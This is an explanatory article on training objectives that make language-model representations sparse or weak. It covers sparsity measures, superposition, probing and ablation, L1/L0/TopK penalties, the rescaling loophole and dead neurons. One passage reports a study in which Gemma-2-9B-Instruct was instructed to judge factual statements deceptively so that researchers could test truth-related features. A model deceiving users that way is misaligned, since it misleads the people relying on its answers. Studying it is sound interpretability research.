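# Training objectives for sparse and weak representations in language models

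## What sparse and weak representations are, and how they are measured

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. To compute these probabilities, it turns each token into lists of numbers called internal representations. A representation is sparse if few of its numbers are nonzero. It is weak if its numbers are small or, in other uses of the word, if they carry little information or have little effect on the output. Ordinary training aims for neither property, but researchers have added objectives that encourage one or the other, often hoping to make models easier for people to understand. For example, a representation with three nonzero numbers leaves fewer things to explain than one with three thousand.

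### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as keeping a running total for each token. The model looks up a starting vector for the token, and each layer then adds further vectors to it. This running total is called the residual stream, and it has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

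Each layer adds to the residual stream twice, first through attention and then through the feed-forward block, also called the MLP. Attention moves information between tokens by reading from the residual stream of one token and writing to that of another. The MLP works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the size of the residual stream. The entries between the two matrices are the block's neurons, and the value of a neuron on a given input is its activation. There are typically four times as many neurons as residual stream dimensions. Before attention and again before the MLP, a normalisation layer (LayerNorm or RMSNorm) rescales the vector to a standard size.

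After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. Training adjusts all the matrices to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative log probability that the model gave to the actual next token. This loss depends only on the probabilities, not on how many neurons were active in producing them.

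### Sparse is not the same as weak

Sparsity depends on how a vector's size is spread over its entries, while weakness depends on how small the vector is overall. The vector (10, 0, 0, 0) is sparse because only one entry is nonzero, but that entry is too large for the vector to be weak. The vector (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) is weak but not sparse, since its size is spread evenly. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) require that a measure of sparsity stay the same when every entry is multiplied by the same positive constant. They took the idea from the economics of inequality, where making everyone ten times richer leaves inequality unchanged.

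"Weak" has no settled meaning in this literature. It can mean that a representation has small magnitude, that it carries little information about the text that produced it, or that it has little causal effect, so deleting it barely changes the model's output. A representation can be weak in any one of these senses without being weak in the others.

Small magnitude is hard to define inside a transformer because normalisation layers rescale vectors. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, then applies a learned rescaling. Before that learned rescaling, both (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (100, 100, 100, 100) become (1, 1, 1, 1), while (10, 0, 0, 0) becomes (2, 0, 0, 0). Shrinking a whole residual stream may therefore change nothing downstream. Normalisation preserves a vector's sparsity and the size of each part relative to the rest.

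### Measuring sparsity

The simplest measure is L0, the number of nonzero entries. It works well only when the architecture sets entries to exactly zero. As Hurley and Rickard point out, L0 counts an infinitesimally small value the same as a large one, so a little noise ruins the measure. Counting only the entries above some threshold helps, but the result then depends on the threshold.

Other measures take account of size. The Hoyer index, which Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, introduced for decomposing images into parts, compares L1, the sum of absolute values, with L2, the Euclidean length:

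Hoyer index = (√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1)

Here n is the number of entries. For (1, 0, 0, 0), L1 and L2 are both 1, so the index is (2 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 1. For (1, 1, 1, 1), L1 is 4 and L2 is 2, so the index is (2 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 0. The index is 1 only when a single entry is nonzero, and 0 only when all entries are equal in size.

The participation ratio estimates how many entries are effectively active:

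participation ratio = (Σh²)² / Σh⁴

It is 1²/1 = 1 for (1, 0, 0, 0) and 4²/4 = 4 for (1, 1, 1, 1). Low values mean sparse.

For vectors whose entries are never exactly zero, researchers also use kurtosis, which grows when a few values are far from the rest. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, chose it for the residual stream because the entries there are never exactly zero. Hurley and Rickard's version is Σh⁴/(Σh²)², the reciprocal of the participation ratio. When the entries average zero, the textbook version equals this value times n, the number of entries. It is near 3 for normally distributed values at any width.

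| Vector | L0 | Hoyer index | Participation ratio | Kurtosis, Σh⁴/(Σh²)² | L2 (size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.25 | 2 |
| (1, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 4 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (10, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

The third row shows the problem with L0. Three entries of 0.01 raise it from 1 to 4 but barely change the other indices. The last two rows have the same sparsity as the first two, and only the measure in the final column distinguishes them.

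All of these indices depend on width. Joining two copies of (1, 0, 0, 0) end to end lowers the Hoyer index from 1 to 0.77, although the share of active entries stays the same. This matters when comparing a narrow layer with a wide one. Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures against six requirements, and only the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality, met them all.

The name "participation ratio" also covers a second quantity, which describes a whole collection of representations. It is calculated from the covariance matrix of many tokens' vectors, with the eigenvalues taking the place of the squared entries. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) explains that this ratio runs from 1, when all the variation lies along one direction, to d, when the variation is equal in all d directions. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive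 learning* (2025) also applies the ratio to weight matrices, using their squared singular values. A collection can have a high ratio even when each vector in it has a low one. Suppose a layer has four neurons and each token activates exactly one of them, with all four activated equally often. Each vector then has a participation ratio of 1, while the collection has a ratio of 3, the highest possible for four distinct vectors once their average is subtracted.

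All the entry-by-entry measures depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has the same length, but its Hoyer index falls from 1 to 0. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the residual stream leaves the model's behavior unchanged if every matrix that reads from or writes to it is rotated to match. The stream's individual entries therefore need not mean anything. Neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, which makes their axes special. Counting active neurons therefore gives information about the model's computation that counting active residual-stream entries in an ordinary transformer may not.

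### Features that share dimensions

Directions in the space of activations may have meaning even if single entries do not. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, often as such a direction. For example, a feature might be that the text is a question, or that it is about dogs. It is hard to define a feature more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered several definitions and used one in which a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular.

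Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) formalize the idea in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* If feature i has value zᵢ on some text and direction aᵢ, the representation is the sum h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ. A later layer or an outside observer reads feature i by taking the inner product of h with some vector bᵢ. The result is zᵢ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ plus a term zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ for every other feature j. These extra terms are interference, the error that one feature causes in the reading of another because their directions overlap. Positive interference makes an absent feature look present, and negative interference hides a present one.

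When there are no more features than dimensions, every feature can have a direction at right angles to all the others, so the features don't interfere. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that must then overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of the inputs, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

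Trigonometry shows why rarity matters. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, its two neighbours each read 0.31 and the two far corners each read −0.81. A threshold somewhat above 0.31 removes all four errors. If features 1 and 3 are both active with value 1, their directions add up to a vector of length 0.62 that points exactly at feature 2, the corner between them. Feature 2 alone with value 0.62 would produce the same vector, so later layers receive the same input in both cases. If such coincidences are rare enough, the network has a lower loss when it makes these mistakes than when it leaves out three features.

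"Sparse" here means that each feature is absent from most inputs, even though the representation itself is dense. Feature 2 alone gives the vector (0.31, 0.95), in which both entries are nonzero. In general, superposition encodes a long list of features, most of them inactive, in a short vector whose entries are nearly all nonzero. Garg and colleagues showed that if at most k features are active at once and each must be readable by a single inner product, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly with k² and only with the logarithm of the number of features. A model can therefore store far more features than it has dimensions, as long as few of them occur together.

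If the two axes of the pentagon are neurons and feature 1 lies on the first axis, the first neuron takes a positive value for features 1, 2 and 5. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to a single feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, but they can also arise without it. For example, two features along (1, 1) and (1, −1) do not interfere, yet each neuron responds to both features.

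The phrase "weak superposition" adds a fourth use of "weak", which refers to how many features share the available dimensions, not to small activations. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) calls superposition weak when a model represents only the most frequent features, without interference, and ignores the rest. Superposition is strong when the model represents all features and they overlap. In the paper's toy model, a well-represented feature has a direction vector of length close to 1 in both cases.

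### Measuring strength

How strongly a model represents one feature can be measured in at least four ways. The first is the norm, which is the length of the vector that the feature contributes. The second is the share of variance, which is the proportion of variation in the representations across inputs that the feature's value accounts for. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) computes it by regressing the representations on the feature. The third is the accuracy of a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the feature from the representation h. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the usual linear form, ŷ = g(Wh + b), in which only W and b are learned and the language model stays fixed. The fourth is how much the output changes under ablation, which means replacing a component with zero or its average value,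 or deleting a direction.

Without noise, a feature with small magnitude need not carry little information. Suppose a and b are each +1 or −1 at random, and the representation is (10a, 0.1b). The second feature accounts for about one ten-thousandth of the variance, and deleting it barely changes the length of the vector. A probe can still read b without error by multiplying the second entry by ten. The next layer of the model can do the same, in which case the whole output may depend on b. The next layer can also give that entry a weight of zero, in which case b has no effect on the output even though a probe can read it. A normalisation layer in between would not change any of this, because it preserves the ratio of the two entries. Noise would, because if every entry had a random error of size 1, the second feature would be nearly lost.

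Trained networks show the same gaps. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two properties of its input, an easy one that is a linear function of the input and a hard one that is highly nonlinear. The network got both right on new data, and its last step was a linear readout for both. Yet in the layer just before that readout, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, so an analysis of only the main directions of variation would have missed the hard property. The gap was partly due to the order of learning, and it narrowed when the network learned the hard property first.

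Probe accuracy errs in the other direction, because a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label. Researchers check for this with control tasks that give words random labels (*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, 2026). Even a probe that hasn't memorised the labels shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, uses the information that probes can find in its last layer. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it had found, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until no probe could beat guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered representation.

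Probes recognised the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy and fine-grained parts of speech with 90%. Removing phrase starts barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%, while removing parts of speech cut it from 94.1% to 12.3%. Much of that drop came from the number of directions removed, since removing 585 random directions, as many as were removed for parts of speech, already lowered accuracy to 56.5%. The rest was due to the information in those particular directions. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's own training, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends by 1.5, slightly more than the random controls did. It was therefore nearly true that phrase boundaries were readable but unused, though this depended on the test.

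Many studies use a simpler version of this experiment and delete only the one direction that the probe found. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that this version answers neither question. Suppose a model stores a yes-or-no value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first entry. Deleting that entry leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can still read y from the second entry. The model's performance collapses if it uses the first entry and doesn't change if it uses the second, but the information is still present in both cases. Jiang found this pattern in small sequence models. In a pretrained Mamba model, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, that tracked whether a string held an odd or even number of ones, deleting the single direction reduced accuracy by 0.02%, while properly erasing the information eliminated almost all of the accuracy. Jiang proposes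 training a new probe after the deletion to check that it fails, and comparing the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. Even then, the test covers only information that a linear probe can find. In every pretrained model Jiang studied, probes read a variable best several layers after the layer where deleting it did the most harm.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) directly tested small but important parts of a representation in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements deceptively, and split its residual stream into features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions. They then deleted features that both aligned with a probe for truth and had a large estimated effect on the answer. This removed 5.7% of the vector's length on average,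 and flipped the model's answer between "true" and "false" on 13% of statements with 16 features deleted and 27% with 54. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6% of answers, and deleting random features flipped 1%. In five repeat runs with an intermediate number of features, the contrast was smaller, about 10% against 6%. This is one probe on one model, but the result matches the invented example, in which the output depends on a small part of the vector and mostly ignores other parts that a probe picks up.

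Information can also, at least in principle, be essential to a computation but unreadable by a simple probe. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data. No simple probe can distinguish the encrypted numbers from noise, yet the calculation depends on them entirely. A low probe score is therefore poor evidence that a representation is weak in the causal sense.

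### Scoring interpretability

A neuron can be sparse and influential and still make no sense to a person. To test on a large scale whether neurons make sense, researchers use another language model as the judge. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) started this practice at OpenAI. Researchers gave GPT-4 passages on which a GPT-2 neuron was active, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of the pattern. Using only that description, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation token by token on a set of passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

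Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced this simulation with yes-or-no questions that take less compute. In detection, the scoring model identifies which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, use a detection test in which a model describes a neuron from the passages that activate it most strongly, then sorts 20 held-out passages into active and silent, with ten of each. Guessing scores 0.5. Neurons in their small transformers without any sparsity constraint averaged between 0.57 and 0.67, with the narrowest model only slightly above chance.

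These scores are noisy. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch et al., 2026) rescored the same features while changing the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions, and the wording. On every metric, these choices together changed the scores more than the type of sparse autoencoder did. Detection scores were the most stable, while fuzzing scores were unreliable throughout. On most metrics, the ten best features from one random draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance. Averages were more stable. On the smaller model, mean detection scores stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four corpora. A large difference between two models' averages can therefore be informative even when the score of a particular neuron is not.

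The usual scores also test only what activates a feature, leaving out its effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made the model produce words about reputation but had no simple description in terms of its input. For such cases they proposed intervention scoring, which manipulates the feature and tests whether a description fits the text the model then writes.

A circuit is a small set of connected components that carries out one behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark. To measure circuit size, Gao and colleagues search for the smallest set of components that still does the task to a fixed standard when every other component is frozen at its average activation. They then count the edges, meaning the nonzero weights between the remaining components. One neuron that reads from one entry of the residual stream and writes to another makes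 two edges. They also ablate only the circuit, which should destroy the behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues run both tests and score each one by dividing the probability of the right token under ablation by its probability in the intact model. However, they count neurons instead of edges and set the ablated neurons to zero, so circuit sizes in the two papers are not directly comparable. A small circuit can also be hard to understand. Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, and working out by hand what the parts were doing took them about a researcher-day for each of three circuits.

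## How a training objective makes a representation sparse or weak

Cross-entropy loss depends only on the model's predictions, so any pressure towards sparse or small representations has to come from somewhere else. The usual method is to add a second term to the loss:

total loss = cross-entropy + λR(h)

Here h is the set of numbers to keep sparse or small, R(h) is a penalty that grows as they become denser or larger, and λ is the penalty's weight. Increasing λ lowers R(h) but makes predictions worse.

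The numbers in h can come from almost any part of the model. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) penalises the absolute value of neuron activations, averaged over neurons, tokens and layers. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2026) penalises the expected number of token pairs between which attention moves information. *FactorEngram* (2026) adds a memory for short runs of tokens to a language model and penalises the coefficients that combine the memory's components. Other objectives act on the residual stream or the model's weights.

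*Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) points out that penalising activations is mathematically very different from penalising weights. A weight of zero removes a connection for every text. An activation can be zero on one token and large on the next, so sparse activations limit how many neurons are active on each token.

### Why L1 gives zeros and L2 gives small values

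The two most common penalties are L1 and squared L2. We can see how they differ by looking at a single entry h. Suppose the predictions are best when h equals a, and the loss grows with the squared distance between h and a.

With an L1 penalty, training minimises ½(h − a)² + λ|h|. Take a to be positive. For h above zero, the slope of this sum is h − a + λ, which is zero at h = a − λ. If a is greater than λ, that is the minimum. If a is smaller than λ, the slope is positive for every h above zero, so reducing h always helps until it reaches zero. Going below zero makes both terms worse, so h stays at exactly zero. Negative values of a behave as the mirror image, which gives a rule called soft thresholding:

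h = sign(a) · max(|a| − λ, 0)

With an L2 penalty, training minimises ½(h − a)² + ½μh², where μ is the strength of the penalty. The slope, h − a + μh, is zero at h = a/(1 + μ). This value is smaller than a, but it is zero only when a is zero.

The difference comes from the penalties' slopes near zero. The L1 penalty has slope λ however small h is, whereas the L2 penalty has slope μh, which shrinks with h. With λ = μ = 0.5 and h = 0.01, the slope pushing h towards zero is 0.5 for L1 and 0.005 for L2.

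The table shows the results of applying both rules to a = (3, 0.8, 0.2) with λ = μ = 0.5. It also includes TopK, which keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

| Method | Result | L2 (size) | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0.8, 0.2) | 3.11 | 1.15 |
| L1 penalty | (2.5, 0.3, 0) | 2.52 | 1.03 |
| L2 penalty | (2, 0.53, 0.13) | 2.07 | 1.15 |
| TopK, k = 1 | (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 1 |

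The L2 penalty multiplies every entry by two thirds, so the vector becomes weaker in magnitude but no sparser. The L1 penalty makes it both sparser and weaker. TopK makes it sparser without changing the entry it keeps.

In a real model, the predictions depend more on some entries than on others. If the loss is ½κ(h − a)², where κ measures how strongly the predictions depend on the entry, L1 subtracts λ/κ instead of λ, so it shrinks the more important entries less. More generally, an entry can stay at zero if moving it slightly in either direction would reduce the cross-entropy by less than λ per unit.

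L1 also shrinks the entries that stay nonzero. In the earlier example, the largest entry fell from 3 to 2.5, although sparsity did not require this. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a sparse autoencoder with a single feature and λ = 1 that outputs ½ when the correct value is 1, because it minimises (1 − h)² + |h|, whose slope, −2(1 − h) + 1, is zero at h = ½. According to the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), shrinking can lower the loss even when the model already has the right set of nonzero entries.

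Some penalties shrink large values less, such as log(1 + h²), which *Practical recommendations* calls a close cousin of L1. Its slope is 2h/(1 + h²), which is 1 at h = 1 but only about 0.2 at h = 10. However, the slope also approaches zero as h does, so like L2, this penalty doesn't produce exact zeros.

Even with an L1 penalty, ordinary gradient descent rarely makes a value exactly zero, because its steps overshoot from one side of zero to the other. *Improved Training of Sparse Coding Variational Autoencoder via Weight Normalization* (2021) describes an older sparse coding algorithm that solves this by applying a soft threshold after every gradient step. Sparse coding represents each input as a sum of a few learned patterns. In neural networks, the zeros usually come from the activation function instead. ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, so the penalty only has to push a neuron's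 input below zero. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) notes that a ReLU with a bias is itself a one-sided soft threshold. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) puts a two-sided soft threshold before every matrix multiplication in a language model.

SiLU, which is smoother than ReLU and common in recent language models, almost never outputs exactly zero, so Cetin and colleagues went back to ReLU. *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026) instead takes a model already trained with SiLU and replaces the function only for negative inputs, which disturbs the model less than switching fully to ReLU would.

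### Penalising the count directly

An L0 penalty adds λ to the loss for every nonzero entry, whatever its size. For a single entry, keeping h = a adds λ and setting h to zero adds ½a², so the loss is lower with h = a when |a| is above √(2λ). With λ = 0.5, this threshold is 1, and the example vector becomes (3, 0, 0), with no shrinkage of the remaining entry.

Gradient descent needs a slope to follow, and the count of nonzero entries doesn't provide one. Reducing an entry from 2 to 1.9, or from 0.2 to 0.1, leaves the count unchanged. The count changes only when an entry reaches zero, and then it drops by one. Trying every combination isn't feasible either, because n entries can be on or off in 2ⁿ ways.

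Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, multiply each weight by a random gate between 0 and 1, drawn afresh during training, and penalise the probability that the gate is not zero. Unlike the number of nonzero weights, this probability changes smoothly, so gradient descent can reduce it. To draw a gate, they take a random number between 0 and 1, stretch its range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, then set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. This produces some gates that are exactly zero or one, while the values in between provide a gradient. With the settings they use as an illustration, about 23% of draws are exactly zero and another 23% exactly one. After training, they replace the random gates with fixed ones.

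A second approach keeps the jump but uses a substitute gradient during training. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) uses this approach to train sparse autoencoders with an activation function called JumpReLU, which passes a value unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise outputs zero. Both the function and the L0 penalty are piecewise constant in the threshold, so the true gradient cannot be used to learn the threshold. The substitute gradient is nonzero only when a value falls inside a narrow window around the threshold. If the threshold is 1 and the window is 0.1 wide, only values between 0.95 and 1.05 help to adjust it. A wider window uses more of the data but approximates the true effect less closely. Louizos and colleagues object that such substitute gradients are biased because they ignore the jump that the model applies.

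### Hard limits

TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. Cross-entropy alone determines which entries become large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) adopted TopK in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* because it sets L0 directly, without a search for the right λ, and avoids the shrinkage of L1. Some versions rank entries by absolute value, which also keeps large negative ones.

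With TopK, a small change in the input can swap the kth largest entry with the next largest, which makes the output jump. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) warns that such jumps may slow training. TopK also sets the same limit for every token, even if some tokens require more active entries than others. Draye and colleagues rejected TopK for attention partly because it gives every attention head the same k regardless of context.

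Hard limits also work for weights. At every training step of Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers, the optimiser updates all the weights, then the training procedure keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It still computes gradients for the zeroed weights, so a weight can become nonzero again if its next update is large enough.

### Changing the pressure during training

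A strict limit at the start of training can remove entries before the model has found a use for them. Many recipes therefore begin with a dense model and tighten the limit gradually. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, mix the dense activations with the TopK ones:

output = α · (dense activations) + (1 − α) · (TopK activations)

The factor α falls linearly from 1 to 0 over the first 20% of training. Halfway through this decline, the example vector with k = 1 would be (3, 0.4, 0.1), so entries outside the top k still have some influence and receive gradients. Gao and colleagues reduce the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training, or over the first 80% for their largest and sparsest models. Their gradual schedule helped only when they also raised the learning rate as the weights became sparser. The equivalent for a penalty is to increase λ slowly,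 as *Event-Driven Language Models* does.

Changing λ during training can also bring a model to a chosen level of sparsity. The sparsity a given λ produces depends on model size, so a value found on a small model may not suit a large one. *Model Casting* sets a target share of zeros and checks the actual share at each step. It multiplies λ by a fixed number β, slightly above 1, when there are too few zeros, and divides it by β when there are too many.

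A constraint reverses the choice. Instead of choosing λ and accepting whatever loss results, researchers choose the worst acceptable loss, τ, and minimise the penalty within it:

minimise R(h) subject to cross-entropy ≤ τ

Rezende and Viola (2018) developed the usual algorithm in *Taming VAEs*, for models that compress images into short codes. Applied to a language model, it minimises R(h) + ν(cross-entropy − τ) and adjusts the multiplier ν during training. ν rises while the cross-entropy is above τ, which gives the predictions more weight, and falls once it is below τ, so that the penalty R(h) dominates again. The pressure towards sparsity therefore increases until the predictions become worse than τ allows. Rezende and Viola argue that an acceptable level of performance is easier to specify than an abstract penalty weight. Draye and colleagues apply the method to attention, with τ set near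 the original model's loss.

In simple cases a constraint and a penalty give the same result. For the example vector, the L1 result (2.5, 0.3, 0) has a squared-error loss of ½(0.25 + 0.25 + 0.04) = 0.27. Minimising the sum of absolute values while holding that loss to at most 0.27 gives the same vector. With a constraint, a person has to choose the maximum loss instead of the weight of the penalty.

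Training can also minimise the loss subject to a constraint on sparsity. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022) does this for weights. The multiplier grows for as long as the model is too dense, and can then make the model much sparser than the target. Resetting the multiplier corrects this.

### The rescaling loophole

Penalties on size have a more basic weakness, which is that a model can make its activations smaller without changing anything that it computes. Suppose that an MLP has activations h = ReLU(Wx) and output Vh. Divide the incoming weights W by some number c above 1, and multiply the outgoing weights V by c. Since ReLU(Wx/c) = ReLU(Wx)/c, the activations become h/c, and the output is

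(cV)(h/c) = Vh

The predictions therefore stay the same, but the L1 penalty is c times smaller and a squared L2 penalty is c² times smaller. With c = 100, the activations (2.5, 0.3, 0) become (0.025, 0.003, 0), and the L1 penalty falls from 2.8 to 0.028. The same two entries are nonzero, in the same proportion. Since c can be arbitrarily large, the penalty can get arbitrarily close to zero without making the representation any sparser.

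The activations shrink, but they carry the same information and have the same effect on the output. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* shows that this problem affects every smooth penalty that is lowest at zero, and that adding more nonlinear layers after h generally does not remove it.

Many recent models use a gated MLP, in which h is the product of xW₁ and σ(xW₂), where σ is the activation function. Dividing W₁ by c divides h by c whatever σ is, so the loophole is exact even for smooth functions such as SiLU, for which the argument about ReLU would not hold.

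A normalisation layer makes rescaling easier still, because the outgoing weights don't have to grow. If the penalty applies to the residual stream, training can shrink the stream by dividing the starting vectors of all tokens, and every matrix and bias that writes to the stream, by a constant c. Each attention layer and MLP still reads the same normalised copy of the stream but writes a vector c times smaller, so the whole stream is c times smaller. The final normalisation layer removes the difference before the model computes its scores. The only limits are numerical precision and a small constant that normalisation layers add to avoid dividing by zero. The softmax linear units discussed later provide evidence that trained transformers use normalisation in a related way.

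van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, found the same effect for penalties on weights. If a normalisation layer follows a weight matrix, halving the whole matrix leaves the function unchanged. An L2 penalty then makes the weights smaller without making the function any simpler, and λ has no influence on which function is best.

Such a penalty still affects training. A gradient step of a given size changes small weights by a larger proportion, and the gradient also grows as the weights shrink. Under plain gradient descent, halving the weights quadruples the effective learning rate. A change in results after adding a penalty can therefore come from faster learning rather than simpler representations.

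### What narrows the loophole

Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training, makes large outgoing weights costly. Suppose that a neuron has average absolute activation A and an outgoing weight vector of length V, and treat weight decay as an L2 penalty of strength δ. After rescaling by c, the two costs add up to

λA/c + ½δV²c²

If we ignore the incoming weights, the total penalty is lowest when c³ = λA/(δV²), so increasing c no longer reduces it indefinitely. For example, if A and V are both 1 and λ is a thousand times δ, the best c is 10. At the best c, the total penalty is 1.5 · δ^(1/3) · (λAV)^(2/3). This depends on A and V only through their product, which is the typical size of the neuron's contribution to the output. Rescaling can't change that product, so the L1 penalty and weight decay together do penalize using the neuron. Cetin and colleagues train with weight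 decay at a strength of 0.1.

Weight decay doesn't help with the residual stream, however, because the loophole there shrinks the weights that write to it, which both weight decay and the penalty encourage.

A stricter remedy is to fix the length of the outgoing weights. Sparse coding has long limited each pattern to a length of at most 1, and *Gated Sparse Autoencoders* fixes the length of each feature's outgoing weight vector at exactly 1. This works well for an autoencoder because its output has to match a target of fixed size. In a transformer it is only a partial remedy, because a later normalisation layer can still restore the scale if everything written to the stream shrinks together.

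Researchers can also include the outgoing weights in the penalty. If neuron i has activation hᵢ and outgoing weight vector vᵢ, the penalty Σ|hᵢ|·‖vᵢ‖ stays the same when hᵢ shrinks by a factor of c and vᵢ grows by the same factor. Draye and colleagues use a variant of this penalty for the sparse feature model they use to analyse their transformers.

Scale-free penalties go further and ignore size altogether. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses a reversed form of the Hoyer index:

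penalty = (L1/L2 − 1) / (√n − 1)

The penalty is 0 when only one entry is nonzero and 1 when all entries are equal in size. It is 0.39 for both (3, 0.8, 0.2) and (0.03, 0.008, 0.002), so shrinking the vector does not reduce it. In that work, the n entries are one feature's values on many different tokens, measured from a learned baseline. The penalty therefore encourages each feature to be active on few tokens, which is not quite the same as encouraging each token to have few active features.

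Rescaling doesn't affect counts and hard limits either, since dividing by c changes neither the number of nonzero entries nor their order. But a representation can still carry a lot of information in the sizes of the k surviving numbers and in the choice of which k survive. With one active neuron out of four, that choice can distinguish four cases, and with one out of eight it can distinguish eight. This is one reason a model can compensate for greater sparsity with more neurons, as *Practical recommendations* observes. Takahashi and colleagues use this by widening the residual stream of their TopK models.

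*Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026) links the sparsity that arises in ordinary training, without a penalty on activations, to the size of the MLP's inputs, with larger inputs favouring sparser activations. The normalisation layer's learned scaling factors can shrink these inputs and so reduce sparsity. To prevent this, the paper proposes keeping every scaling factor at 1 or above.

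### Dead neurons

Pushing activations towards zero can also turn a neuron off permanently. If the input to a ReLU neuron is negative on every token, its output is always zero, and so is the gradient that reaches its weights. The loss can then no longer change those weights, so the neuron usually keeps outputting zero. TopK has a similar effect on a neuron whose activation is never among the k largest.

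An L1 penalty makes a neuron more likely to stop activating, because it pushes the neuron's activation down whenever the neuron is active. If the neuron's output is not yet useful, nothing pushes the activation back up. A 2024 update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread suggests that some sparse autoencoder features almost never activate because they never learned a useful direction to write to, so each activation only led to further suppression.

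Dead neurons can be very common. In the language models of Cetin and colleagues, over 30% of neurons were dead at the recommended penalty, most of them after only about 1,000 training steps. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found up to 90% dead features in sparse autoencoders trained without countermeasures. The two figures use different definitions of dead: Cetin and colleagues require about a million tokens without activation, and Gao and colleagues require ten million. Dead neurons waste computation and distort measures of sparsity. A layer in which half the neurons are always off has a low L0 on every token, even if its other neurons fire on almost every token.

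Cetin and colleagues tried two remedies on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the first, they trained for 5,000 steps without the penalty, then increased it gradually over the next 5,000. This almost eliminated dead neurons but made the model much less sparse. Even with a penalty fifteen times the recommended one, 108 neurons per layer were active on an average token, compared with 29 under the standard recipe. Larger penalties made training unstable.

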